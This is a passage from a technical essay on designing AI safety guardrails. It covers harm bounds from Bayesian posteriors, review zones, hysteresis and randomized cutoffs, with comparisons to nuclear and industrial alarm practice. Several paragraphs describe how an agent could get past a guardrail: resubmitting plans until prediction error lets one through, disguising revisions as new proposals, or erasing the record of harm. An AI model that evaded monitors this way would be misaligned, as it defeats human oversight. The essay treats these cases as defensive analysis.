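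Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. In one of their examples, the agent does better than a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose no one has yet deleted a certain database. One possible model of the world is identical to the true one until someone deletes the database, after which the agent never gets any reward again. Nothing observed before a deletion can count against this model. If it is among the models the agent considers, deleting the database has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent must choose something else or ask the mentor.

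The argument works even if the designers have never thought of the event and could not define it, as long as a program within the agent's computational limits could recognize it. The probability that the agent, acting without the mentor, ever causes the first such event is at most (1 − the chosen share) divided by the prior weight of the disaster model. If that weight is one in a million, keeping this bound at 1% requires the agent to cover 99.999999% of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because the posterior at its end could serve as a new prior with much more weight on the true model.

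This protection also gives the agent reason to avoid a useful tool that nobody has tried before, so someone else may have to use it first. It doesn't stop the mentor from causing a disaster that the agent would have avoided. The results about the mentor's performance and the falling number of requests apply in the long run, but they don't specify how many steps that takes. Exact calculation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

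Covering a share of the posterior does not remove the second knife edge either. In the four-theory example, A and B together have exactly 90% of the posterior, so a rule that had to cover more than 90% would include C, and the worst harm probability would be 4%. After the same small shift, A and B would have 90.3%, so C would drop out and the worst harm probability would again be 0.5%.

### When the true theory is not on the list

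These guarantees all assume that the true theory has some prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to the online forum LessWrong, argues that this assumption contains much of what the guarantee is meant to establish. Checking it would require verifying that the system's list includes an adequate model of the world, and a developer who could do that would already have solved much of the safety problem. The forum's automatic filter rejected the note under its ban on text written with language models, so the note has little authority as a source, but readers can check its main points against the paper.

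The note is right that the harm bound gives no guarantee if the true theory is missing. For independent data, the paper shows that the posterior then moves towards the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. But a theory can predict the observations well and still be wrong about harm. The posterior also may not settle. In a case like one in the paper's appendix, a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two theories, one that it lands heads 60% of the time and one that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior weights swing back and forth forever, with each theory's weight repeatedly coming close to 1.

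That could lead directly to a wrong release. Suppose the 60% theory gives an action a harm probability of 0.1%, the 40% theory gives it 5%, and the correct value is 2%. With equal starting weights and α = 0.05, the 40% theory is excluded once the coin has landed heads eight more times than tails. A fair coin is certain to reach that lead eventually. The bound is then 0.1%, and the guardrail releases an action with twice the permitted risk.

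Another objection in the note is that the proofs require a countable list of theories. This is a smaller problem, since every theory a computer can run is a program, and there are only countably many programs. Cohen and Hutter consider such a list and say it is large enough that assuming it contains the true theory is harmless.

A list that broad weakens the charge of circularity, because the developer no longer has to know in advance which models are adequate. But it makes the prior weight of each theory tiny. A common kind of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description, so a theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 99% guarantee would then require α below about 8 × 10⁻³³. The plausible set would contain almost every theory that the data had not flatly contradicted, including theories on which nearly any new action is dangerous.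 With a narrow list, the developer can use a reasonable α but risks leaving out the true theory.

### From the worst case back to the average

The 2026 Scientist AI guardrail compares the predictor's estimate of the posterior, which already averages over theories, with a conservatively chosen threshold, rather than taking a maximum over theories. Bengio and colleagues expect that if the predictor gives weight to a hazardous reading of a safety-relevant statement, the estimated harm will rise and push the guardrail towards withholding. The 2026 paper also defines safety relative to the posterior instead of the true theory, so it does not give the guarantee that the 2024 bounds give.

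Using the average avoids the search for a pessimistic theory and the abrupt change in the decision when a theory enters or leaves the plausible set. But it gives an unlikely theory only as much influence as its weight allows. With a trigger of 0.4 and a 0.1% chance of harm if the system abstains, a theory with less than about 1/2,000 of the weight could not block an answer on its own, even if it predicted certain harm.

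Taking the worst case matters most for theories that the data cannot separate. The 2024 paper describes two theories of what a record of harm means. Under the first, the record shows whether harm occurred, and under the second, harm is defined as whatever the record shows. As long as the recording system works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Their predictions differ for an action that would cause harm and erase the record of it. A guardrail with a low enough α keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering. If the theory that counts the unrecorded harm has 0.5% of the weight, the average harm probability could be only 0.5%, and a guardrail that used this average with a 1% cutoff would allow the action.

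A rule based on the average can also carry a guarantee if its cutoff is lower. The average is at least the true theory's weight times its harm probability. With probability at least 1 − ε, that weight never falls below εw, so the true harm probability is at most the average divided by εw. In the running example, with a prior weight w of 25% and a failure probability ε of 5%, enforcing a 1% limit would require the guardrail to withhold any action with an average harm probability above 0.0125%, one eightieth of the limit. This rule changes continuously with the weights up to the cutoff and needs no list of plausible theories, but it is even stricter than Proposition 4.3.

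## Two cutoffs instead of one, with a review zone or with memory

Lowering a single cutoff protects against errors only by refusing more harmless actions. A guardrail with two cutoffs can instead send an action to a person or a slower check when the prediction falls between the cutoffs. If it evaluates the same activity repeatedly, it can also keep its previous decision until the prediction moves outside that range.

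### How wide a review zone should be

Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether an action is harmful, and the time and delay of each review reduce the value of the outcome by r. The reviewer lets a harmless action through, which is worth 1, and stops a harmful one, which is worth 0. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, review is worth 1 − p − r on average, immediate release is worth 1 − 100p, and withholding is worth 0. Review is therefore better than release when p is above r/99, and better than withholding when p is below 1 − r.

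If a review reduces the payoff by 0.2, the guardrail should release actions whose probability of harm is below about 0.2%, withhold those above 80%, and send the rest to the reviewer. The upper cutoff is high because even an action with a 50% chance of harm has a 50% chance of being worth 1, and finding out which reduces the payoff by only 0.2.

This is a version of Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the usual form for two classes, in which either kind of error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of r. The classifier abstains when the probability of the positive class is between r and 1 − r, so r = 0.2 gives a zone from 20% to 80%. The running example has the same upper border, but its lower border is 99 times lower because releasing a harmful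 action loses 99 times as much as refusing a harmless one.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) presents Chow's rule as the optimal way to decide when to abstain. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that it is optimal only if the posterior probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. However, the predictor's errors matter only near the borders. With a border at 80%, for example, predictions of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

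At each border the two options have the same expected value, about 0.80 at the lower border and 0 at the upper one, so the expected value doesn't jump there even though the treatment of an action changes abruptly. Regret grows much faster with prediction error near the lower border. If the predictor is off by 0.2 percentage points, the regret is at most 0.002 near the upper border and at most 0.198 near the lower one. The latter is almost the same as for a single cutoff at 1%, because the value of a release falls just as steeply near the lower border.

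Under a hard limit, the low border also provides a safety margin. An action the guardrail releases without review has a predicted harm probability of at most 0.2%, so its true probability is at most 0.4%, well below 1%.

All this assumes the reviewer finds out whether the particular action is harmful. Some slower checks only improve the estimate of p, for example by giving the predictor more time to compute. Such a check can remove at most the regret caused by the predictor's error, which is 0.2 at the cutoff and less elsewhere. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.2 and +0.2 points, the check removes an average of 0.05 for a prediction of exactly 1% and nothing for a prediction below 0.8% or above 1.2%. If using the check adds a loss of 0.2, it is never worthwhile, although a perfect reviewer that adds the same loss is worth using for most actions.

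### Reviewers who are busy or make mistakes

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals an hour, with harm probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 10%. Chow's rule with r = 0.2 sends about 980 of the proposals to review. With enough reviewers, the average gain per proposal would rise from 0.05 to 0.75, but few organisations could staff that many reviews.

The process industries have some experience with how many interruptions a person can handle. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands suggest that for one operator, fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely acceptable, about 12 is the most that can be managed, and more than 30 is very likely too many, though they note that not everyone agrees with these numbers. Reviewing a software patch probably takes longer than responding to an alarm, so the limit for a guardrail's reviewer may be lower.

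If one reviewer can handle 12 of the 1,000 proposals, the reviews are best used on the proposals where they add the most value. Below 1%, a review adds 99p − r to the value of releasing the action. Above 1%, it adds 1 − p − r to the value of withholding it. The benefit is therefore greatest at 1% and falls 99 times faster below that point than above it, so the best zone for 12 reviews runs from about 0.999% to 1.119%. These reviews raise the hourly gain from 50 to about 59, compared with about 750 if everything in the full zone went to review. The 12-review zone is also narrower than the predictor's error bound, so an error can again turn a release directly into a refusal.

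If reviewers miss a share m of harmful actions, the lower border of the review zone becomes r/(99(1 − m)) and the upper one becomes (1 − r)/(1 + 99m).

| Share of harmful actions the reviewer misses | Actions worth reviewing at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% to 80% |
| 1% | 0.20% to 40% |
| 10% | 0.22% to 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.40% to 1.6% |

The upper border falls quickly because each missed harmful action loses 99. Wrongly refusing harmless actions matters much less. If the reviewer who misses 10% of harmful actions also refuses 5% of harmless ones, the zone shrinks only slightly, to between 0.28% and 6.9%.

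The miss rate is an average, and some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose actions of one kind have a 5% chance of causing harm, and the reviewer misses half of the harmful ones. Among the actions of that kind that the reviewer approves, the chance of harm is still about 2.6%, above a 1% limit. Such a breach is most likely when the reviewer relies on the same information as the predictor, such as the agent's own description of its plan.

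The miss rate may also rise with the workload. In the example, about 95% of the actions sent to review are harmless, so the reviewer would nearly always be right to approve and might stop looking closely. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in control rooms, where many useless alarms make operators distrust the system and overlook the alarms that matter. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes.

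A small change in the predictions can also overload reviewers. In the earlier example, the agent revises its plans until they pass. If 40% of them end up below the new border of 0.2%, a retraining that raises every prediction by 0.2 percentage points sends all of those plans to review, adding 400 cases an hour. The retraining no longer causes 400 refusals, but the reviewers would have to refuse the extra cases, approve them unread or let them wait.

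### Returning several answers

A classifier can handle borderline cases in a similar way by returning several labels instead of one. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) designed such a rule, with guaranteed stability, in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*. An ordinary classifier scores every label and returns the one with the highest score (the argmax). If two labels have almost equal scores, removing a single training example can change the answer.

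The inflated argmax instead returns every label that could have won clearly if the scores had been slightly different. More precisely, a label is in the set if it leads all others by at least ε/√2 in some list of scores whose straight-line distance from the actual list is less than ε. Soloff and colleagues proved that if two lists of scores are less than ε apart, their sets share at least one label.

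With two labels, the rule creates a review zone around 50%. It returns both labels when their scores differ by less than ε/√2, which at ε = 0.05 means probabilities between about 48.2% and 51.8%. A guardrail would need the zone around its own cutoff, but it would be stable for the same reason. A change in the prediction smaller than the zone's width cannot move an action from one side to the other. With a zone from 0.8% to 1.2%, for example, no shift of less than 0.4 percentage points can turn an automatic release into an automatic refusal.

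With three or more options, such as release, a restricted version and refusal, the inflated argmax has an advantage over simpler rules. It returns a single answer at least as often as any other rule that gives the same protection, always includes the top-scoring label and treats all labels alike.

The guarantee for a whole classifier also requires stable scores. Soloff and colleagues get these from bagging, which means training many models on random parts of the data and averaging their scores. If each model trains on half of n examples and there are L labels, the share of examples whose removal would lead to a set with nothing in common with the original one is at most

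(1 − 1/L) / (ε²(n − 1)).

The bound assumes an exact average over all possible halves. It holds for any type of model and any data, even if an adversary chose them. With 60,000 training examples, ten labels and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.6%. With 1,000 examples and two labels, it is 20%, which is a weak guarantee for a predictor of rare harms.

They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing pictures in ten categories. They removed 500 training examples, one at a time, and checked whether the answers for 10,000 test pictures changed completely. The last column of the table gives the result for the least stable picture.

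| Method | Correct single label | Average number of labels | Removals that changed the answer completely, worst picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| 1,000 bagged networks, argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| 1,000 bagged networks, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

The inflated argmax reduced accuracy only slightly, but it barely improved the stability of a single network, evidently because the scores moved further than the zone could cover. Before choosing the width of a review zone, a guardrail designer should therefore measure how far predictions move when the predictor is retrained. Training the 1,000 small networks and the others in the experiment took four hours on ten processors, but training that many large language models would be far too expensive.

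The guarantee still allows a tiny change to add "withhold" to a set that contained only "release". It also requires only that the answers agree with each other, so a classifier could meet it while giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Blurred lines in safety regulation

Nuclear regulators had to decide how to handle borderline risk estimates long before AI developers did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers them in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which applies when a plant's operator wants to change the design or procedures on which its licence is based. The operator estimates how much the change would increase the frequency of reactor core damage.

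| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, normally without needing the plant's total frequency |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. The guide describes the boundaries between the regions as "intentionally blurry". The shading in its diagrams darkens towards these boundaries, where the NRC reviews a request more intensively and expects a more detailed analysis. A simple calculation may be enough for an estimate far below the boundary.

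The effort spent on a decision rises gradually as the estimate approaches a boundary, although the NRC must still approve or refuse the request. A guardrail could do the same by giving a plan at 0.3% a quick automated check and a plan at 0.9% an hour of an expert's time. That would use scarce reviewers better than giving every case the same review.

The blurring depends on someone being able to exercise judgement. Some programmes let operators approve certain changes themselves, and there the NRC treats the numbers as strict. An operator whose estimate exceeds them has not met the guidelines, but may send the case to the NRC with more information. An automatic guardrail likewise needs a sharp cutoff for the cases it decides alone, and any flexibility has to come from the person who receives the cases beyond it.

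An executive order of May 2025, which the NRC cites in a rulemaking document, directs the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for reactor safety where feasible. Fixed thresholds make decisions easier for applicants to predict and harder for officials to skew than blurred ones do. But when the uncertainty in an estimate is larger than its distance from the threshold, a fixed threshold makes the decision depend on a difference that may not be real.

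British regulators sort risks into three bands. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the bands to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The approach later spread to other major industrial hazards, although HSE explained that the same numerical limits need not apply to all of them. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still describes the approach as central to its decision-making framework. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

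The British middle band requires the operator to reduce the risk, rather than asking somebody to decide whether to accept it. A guardrail could do the same by requiring a safeguard. Suppose that backing up a database before an agent changes it reduces the action's value by 0.1 and halves the probability of harm. If p is the probability of harm without the backup, the action with the backup is worth 0.9 − 50p, which is better than immediate release if p is above 0.2% and better than withholding if p is below 1.8%. Between those two probabilities, the guardrail should require the backup. An action with a 1.5% probability of harm, which the guardrail would otherwise have refused, then goes ahead with a probability of 0.75%. No reviewer has to look at the action, but somebody must have checked that the backup does halve the risk.

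### Blocking at one level and releasing at another

A guardrail often has to judge the same activity many times. For example, an agent may have continuing access to a database while the predictor estimates every minute how likely another minute of access is to cause harm. If the estimate hovers around a single cutoff, the agent will repeatedly lose and regain access, perhaps halfway through a task.

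With hysteresis, the guardrail blocks the agent when the estimate rises above 0.8% and restores access only when it falls below 0.5%. Between the two levels, it leaves the current decision unchanged. If the agent starts with access and the estimates are 0.78%, 0.82%, 0.79% and 0.81%, a guardrail with a single cutoff at 0.8% switches three times, blocking the agent, restoring access and blocking it again. With two levels, the guardrail blocks the agent at 0.82% and makes no further change.

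The number of switches has a simple upper bound. After blocking the agent above 0.8%, the guardrail cannot restore access until the estimate has fallen by at least 0.3 percentage points, and it then cannot block again until the estimate has risen by the same amount. Each switch after the first therefore requires at least 0.3 points of movement. If V is the sum of all rises and falls in the estimate and g is the gap between the levels, then

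number of switches ≤ 1 + V/g.

In the example, the estimate moves by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 points, a total of 0.09. The bound on the number of switches is 1.3, so there can be at most one. With a single cutoff, g is zero and there is no such bound.

The gap must be wide enough to absorb the predictor's error. If the true probability stays at 0.65% and the predictor's error is at most ±0.2 points, estimates can range from 0.45% to 0.85%, and the error alone can cause repeated switching. A gap of 0.4 points, twice the error bound, prevents this. If the guardrail restores access only below 0.4%, it switches at most once while the risk stays constant.

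A designer who has to respect a hard limit should widen the gap by lowering the lower cutoff. Blocking above 0.8% gives the same guarantee as the fixed margin wherever the lower cutoff is, but raising the upper cutoff would lose that guarantee.

If switching does no harm, the gap between the cutoffs only loses value. In the four-step example, the single cutoff also lets the agent work at 0.79%, which is worth 0.21 on average, but it requires two more switches. Hysteresis is therefore better here only if each switch loses more than about 0.105. A loss that large is plausible if an interruption leaves a database update half-finished, but not if the agent can simply wait a minute.

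### Alarms that keep going on and off

With a single cutoff, an industrial alarm can switch on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. Wang and colleagues describe a Chinese power station where an alarm went off whenever the highest and lowest readings from 54 temperature sensors were more than 8 degrees apart. Sensor noise caused 105 alarms in one hour, none of which lasted longer than two readings, taken a second apart. Wang and colleagues cite one estimate that chattering accounts for 10% to 60% of all alarms and another, based on 75 alarm systems, that it accounts for more than 70%.

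The usual remedy is a deadband, a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it. Dunn and Sands write that a deadband of 1% "dramatically reduces chattering", as does an off-delay of five seconds, which keeps an alarm on until the signal has been normal for that long. An off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster of chattering alarms into one. They do not say how much a deadband reduces chattering, but a simple model shows how large the reduction could be.

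Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, the true value is constant and halfway between the two levels, and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Gap between the levels, in standard deviations of the error | Expected alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 2 | 286 |
| 4 | 41 |
| 6 | 2.4 |

A gap of two standard deviations removes about two thirds of the alarms, and widening it to four removes most of the rest. If the error bound of 0.2 points in the running example is two standard deviations, then the gap of 0.4 points is four, and a guardrail that checks an agent every second would still block it 41 times an hour in the worst case. The earlier calculation gave at most one switch because it assumed the error never exceeds its bound. Errors in successive predictions are also unlikely to be independent. If the predictor receives nearly the same information each time,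 its estimates will change more slowly and cause fewer switches, but a wrong estimate will last longer.

Some rules apply hysteresis to a count of events. In guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm flood, a period with too many alarms for an operator to manage, begins above ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate drops below five. A company could similarly pause an AI agent after ten suspicious actions in ten minutes, but the condition for restarting it would have to be something other than a low count, such as passing a test after repair. Pausing the agent stops its suspicious actions, so the count would fall to zero within ten minutes whether or not anyone had fixed the problem.

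Control engineers use the same idea to choose between several controllers for one machine. A supervising program compares how well each would have predicted the machine's recent behaviour, and switches only if another controller is better by a set amount. Otherwise, two controllers that predict about equally well could keep replacing each other, and frequent switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller would keep it stable by itself.

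### What memory costs

A rule with memory can treat cases with the same present risk differently. Suppose two agents both have an estimated risk of 0.6%. One has never been above 0.7% and keeps its access, while the other was at 0.81% an hour ago and remains blocked. Their present risk doesn't justify the difference. An auditor checking the decision also needs every estimate since the last switch.

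The blocked agent loses 0.4 for every step at 0.6%, or 40 over a hundred steps. If the reading of 0.81% was an error, this loss brings no benefit. Hysteresis makes switches rarer, but the effect of each one lasts longer, so a tiny difference at the upper level can matter more than it would with a single cutoff. An agent whose estimate peaks at 0.799% continues working, while one whose estimate peaks at 0.801% may be blocked for a day. A designer can make such accidental blocks rarer by requiring several consecutive estimates above 0.8% before blocking, but a dangerous agent would then have access for longer.

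The starting state can persist in the same way. If the guardrail starts with the agent blocked and the estimate stays at 0.6%, the agent never gets access, although it would have kept access if it had started with it. Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter* warns of a similar problem with off-delays, where a false alarm on a noisy signal may never clear and can then hide a real one because the alarm is already on. A permanently blocked agent is less dangerous than a permanently active alarm, but its operators may get used to the block and override it without checking whether the risk has risen.

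Hysteresis also doesn't help when a decision occurs only once. If an agent proposes to delete a particular database, there is only one risk estimate for that deletion. Memory can still help if the agent revises and resubmits its plan. In the earlier example of an agent that writes 1,000 versions of a plan with a true harm probability of 1.5%, a version gets past a cutoff of 0.8% if the predictor understates its risk by 0.7 percentage points. If every version after the first refusal needed an estimate below 0.5%, the predictor would have to understate the risk by 1 point for a version to pass. The guardrail would have to recognise the versions as the same plan, and an agent that learned the rule could try to disguise a revision as a new proposal.

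No AI developer appears to have published a guardrail, monitoring system or pause policy with one numerical level for stopping and a lower one for restarting. The Scientist AI guardrail applies the same α to an answer whether or not it blocked the previous one. Using two levels would suit ongoing permissions better than single answers, and a designer could combine them with a review zone. If a blocked agent's estimate stayed between 0.5% and 0.8% for an hour, the guardrail could refer the case to a person to decide whether to restore access. One bad reading would then not keep the agent blocked indefinitely, and the reviewer would see one case instead of sixty estimates.

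## Randomized and smoothed decision rules

Rules with two cutoffs still change abruptly at each one. A smoothed rule avoids this by making the response, usually the chance of release, change gradually with the predicted probability. The guardrail then draws a random number to decide each borderline action. The drawbacks are that chance decides some cases that a fixed rule would have decided correctly, and that an agent may be able to keep trying until a draw allows its action.

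### Ramps and logistic curves

The simplest smoothed rule is a linear ramp of width w. The guardrail always releases an action if its predicted harm probability q is below c − w/2 and never releases it if q is above c + w/2. In between, it releases the action with probability

(c + w/2 − q)/w.

With a cutoff of 1% and a width of 0.4 percentage points, the ramp runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. The guardrail releases an action 75% of the time if its prediction is 0.9%, half the time at 1%, and 25% of the time at 1.1%.

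A shift of ε in the prediction changes the chance of release by at most ε/w. On this ramp, a shift of 0.01 points changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas with a single cutoff the same shift can turn a certain release into a certain refusal. Large shifts can still change many decisions. In an earlier example, 40% of proposals had predictions between 0.8% and 1%, and a retraining that raised every prediction by 0.2 points blocked them all. With the ramp, the guardrail would release three quarters of these proposals before the retraining and one quarter afterwards, so the share of all proposals released would fall by 20 percentage points instead of 40.

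A logistic rule replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve. The guardrail releases an action with probability

1/(1 + e^((q − c)/τ)),

where τ sets how gradual the curve is. The curve is steepest at the cutoff, where its slope is 1/(4τ), so τ = 0.1 points makes it as steep as the ramp. The chance of release is then about 88% at 0.8%, 12% at 1.2% and 0.7% at 1.5%. It never quite reaches 0% or 100%.

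A logistic curve is also the best rule under one way of scoring decisions. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) considers a planner who must choose between two treatments using noisy data and who judges a rule by its average squared regret in the worst case. Squaring gives large regrets extra weight. The best share of people to give one of the treatments is a logistic function of a constant times the t-statistic (the estimated benefit divided by its standard error). The planner always splits the population, although the split becomes very uneven when the data clearly favor one treatment.

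### What a ramp loses and what it protects

Suppose that the predictions are exact and that 1% is the break-even point. If an action's harm probability is a distance x from the cutoff and still on the ramp, the guardrail makes the wrong decision with probability 1/2 − x/w. A wrong decision has a regret of 100x, so the expected regret is

100x(1/2 − x/w).

The regret is largest at x = w/4, where it equals 100w/16. For a width of 0.4 percentage points, that is 0.025, a fortieth of the value of a harmless action. The logistic rule with the same steepness has a maximum regret of about 0.028. A single cutoff would produce no regret.

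The comparison changes when the predictor can be off by 0.2 percentage points. A guardrail with a single cutoff may then release an action with a harm probability of almost 1.2%, which gives a regret of almost 0.2. A guardrail with the ramp would release the same action, predicted at about 1%, only half the time, so the expected regret would be 0.1. No other action has a higher expected regret under the ramp, so the ramp halves the largest expected regret.

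Randomizing does not improve the average loss. In the earlier stream of proposals, where harm probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 10% and the predictor understates each one by 0.2 percentage points, the average loss per proposal rises from 0.002 with a single cutoff to about 0.0027 with the ramp. A designer who cares only about the average result from such a stream has no reason to randomize.

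A ramp centred on 1% is also unsuitable if 1% is a hard limit, because the guardrail would sometimes release actions with predictions above it. To rule out a breach, the chance of release must reach zero by c − δ (0.8%). A ramp of the same width would then run from 0.4% to 0.8%. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so the designer would have to cut it off at 0.8%, which brings back a jump, though a smaller one.

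Applying the limit to the chance that a proposal is both released and harmful would allow the guardrail to release an action with a harm probability of 1.5% half the time, because that chance would be only 0.75%. It would also allow the guardrail to release an action that was certain to cause harm, provided it did so in only one draw out of a hundred. A regulator who limited the risk of each released action would be unlikely to accept that.

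### Nearly calibrated forecasts that always mislead

The best theoretical case for smoothing comes from research on calibration. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a forecaster who announces a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Anyone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will carry it on every dry day and get wet without it on every rainy day.

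Yet these forecasts are almost identical to a constant forecast of 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated because it rains on half of all days. The measure of calibration determines whether the forecasts look good or terrible.

| Measure | What it measures | Value for the rain forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to calibration | Average distance between the forecasts and those of the nearest calibrated forecaster | About 0.01 percentage points |
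| Expected calibration error | Average gap between each forecast and how often it rains when the forecaster gives it | 50.01 percentage points |
| Calibration decision loss | The most that any decision maker with payoffs from 0 to 1 could gain by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency | 1 |

The last value is the worst possible, because the umbrella decision always earns 0 when it could always earn 1. Distance to calibration changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly, which makes it convenient for people who train predictors. The other two measures can change abruptly after a small change in the forecasts, as decisions do.

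A guardrail can run into the same problem. Suppose that half of an agent's proposals have a predicted harm of 1.01% but are never harmful, while the other half have a prediction of 0.99% and are harmful 2% of the time. With a cutoff at 1%, the guardrail withholds all the harmless proposals and releases all the risky ones, losing 0.5 per proposal on average. With the ramp, it releases 47.5% of the harmless proposals and 52.5% of the risky ones, and the average loss falls to 0.025. That is close to the result of zero that any rule would get from a predictor that always said 1%. The ramp has not made the predictions informative, and a guardrail with the correct probabilities would gain 0.5 per proposal. But it has stopped a meaningless difference of 0.02 points from deciding everything. (The predictions in this example are off by about one percentage point, five times the usual error bound.)

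### Adding noise to the predictions

Hartline, Wu and Yang asked whether a designer can repair such a predictor without knowing the outcomes. Their algorithm adds random noise to each prediction, and the decision maker then applies an ordinary cutoff to the result. This is another way to build a smoothed rule. If the noise is uniform over a range of width w, the chance that the noisy prediction falls below the cutoff is exactly the linear ramp.

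They chose the noise using differential privacy, a standard originally designed for databases. A database query is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer, so that the answer reveals little about that person. In the forecasting version, a small change in the prediction must barely change the probability of any output. If M(q) is the noisy version of a prediction q, and I is any set of possible outputs, the condition is

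Pr[M(q) is in I] ≤ e^(γ|q − q′|) × Pr[M(q′) is in I]

for every other prediction q′. A smaller γ means that the outputs reveal less about the exact prediction. Noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides, meets this condition when the designer truncates it to keep the result between 0 and 1. Normally distributed noise meets a slightly weaker version.

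If the original predictor's distance to calibration is ε, the noisy predictor's expected calibration error and calibration decision loss are both at most a constant times √ε. The proof compares the original predictor with the nearest calibrated one and adds the same kind of noise to both. Noise of typical size w makes the calibrated predictor worse by an amount of order w. It also makes the two predictors hard to tell apart, because predictions that differ by ε have noisy versions whose distributions differ by only about ε/w. Leaving out constants, the total loss is therefore

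w + ε/w.

Too little noise leaves the decisions unstable, and too much destroys useful information. The sum is smallest at w = √ε, where each term equals √ε.

For the rain forecasts, ε is 0.0001, so this simple version suggests noise of about one percentage point. With the constants that Hartline and colleagues give for normal noise, the best choice is a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. It guarantees an expected calibration error of at most about 5.7 points, compared with 50.01 before.

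No method that sees only the predictions can do better than order √ε in general. Taking ε = 0.0001 again, the proof for a batch of predictions uses a forecaster who says 49% or 51% equally often. On 99% of days, it rains with the stated probability. On the remaining 1%, it always rains after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 51%. A calibrated forecaster could say 50% on these exceptional days and copy the original forecast on all others, which changes the forecasts by only 0.01 percentage points on average. Someone who sees only the original forecasts cannot tell which days are exceptional, so their umbrella decisions are right at most 50.49% of the time. Decisions based on the calibrated forecasts are right 50.99% of the time. The difference is half a percentage point, or √ε/2.

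A similar lower bound holds when predictions arrive one at a time and an adversary chooses both the predictions and the outcomes. For any way of processing the predictions, at least one of two sequences leaves an expected calibration error of at least √ε/8 + ε/2. Over a million predictions, ignoring constants and logarithms, known methods that train directly for good decisions reach a calibration decision loss of about 0.001, while adding noise to a predictor trained for a small distance to calibration cannot get below about 0.01. A developer who can still change the training method should therefore prefer that to adding noise later.

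The guarantee is also weak for a guardrail with very unequal stakes. It assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, but the payoffs in the running example span a range of 100, so the bound must be 100 times larger. For a distance to calibration of 0.01 points, the bound is an average loss of about 11 per proposal, while withholding everything can never lose more than 1 per proposal. The bound covers every decision problem, and a ramp designed for one cutoff can do much better, as in the example with predictions of 0.99% and 1.01%.

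Not every predictor needs the noise. In the rain example, the frequency of rain falls abruptly, from 100% to zero as the forecast rises by 0.02 points. But Hartline and colleagues cite an earlier result that if the predictor's bias changes only gradually with its prediction, the expected calibration error is of order √ε even without noise. A developer can look for abrupt changes by comparing outcomes just below and just above the cutoff, although this takes many cases when harm is rare.

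### Repairing the predictions with outcome data

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss in general, so even a developer who has outcomes can't always measure this loss and correct the predictor until it is small. This is because the loss compares the predictor with every possible correction, including corrections that treat each distinct prediction separately. If no prediction occurs twice, the developer can't tell a real pattern from luck.

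They therefore limited the corrections. The problem remains impossible if the corrected probability is only required to change slowly with the prediction, because it can still oscillate slightly around a decision maker's cutoff, crossing it any number of times and reversing a decision each time. The problem becomes manageable if the correction may only rise as the prediction rises, or if it may cross each level only a fixed number of times.

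This restricted measure still detects the fault in the rain forecasts. A rising correction can't reverse their order, but it can replace both with 50%. A person who then always leaves the umbrella at home is right half the time instead of never. Gopalan and colleagues also proved guarantees for two correction methods that developers already use, isotonic regression and uniform-mass binning. Isotonic regression finds the rising correction that best fits the outcomes. Uniform-mass binning sorts the predictions into groups of equal size and replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its group.

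For a guardrail, either method is better than noise if there are enough outcomes near the cutoff, because it uses evidence to identify which small differences in the predictions are meaningful. With few outcomes, the corrected probability near 1% will be uncertain, and the guardrail will still need a rule for acting on it.

### Randomizing to limit regret

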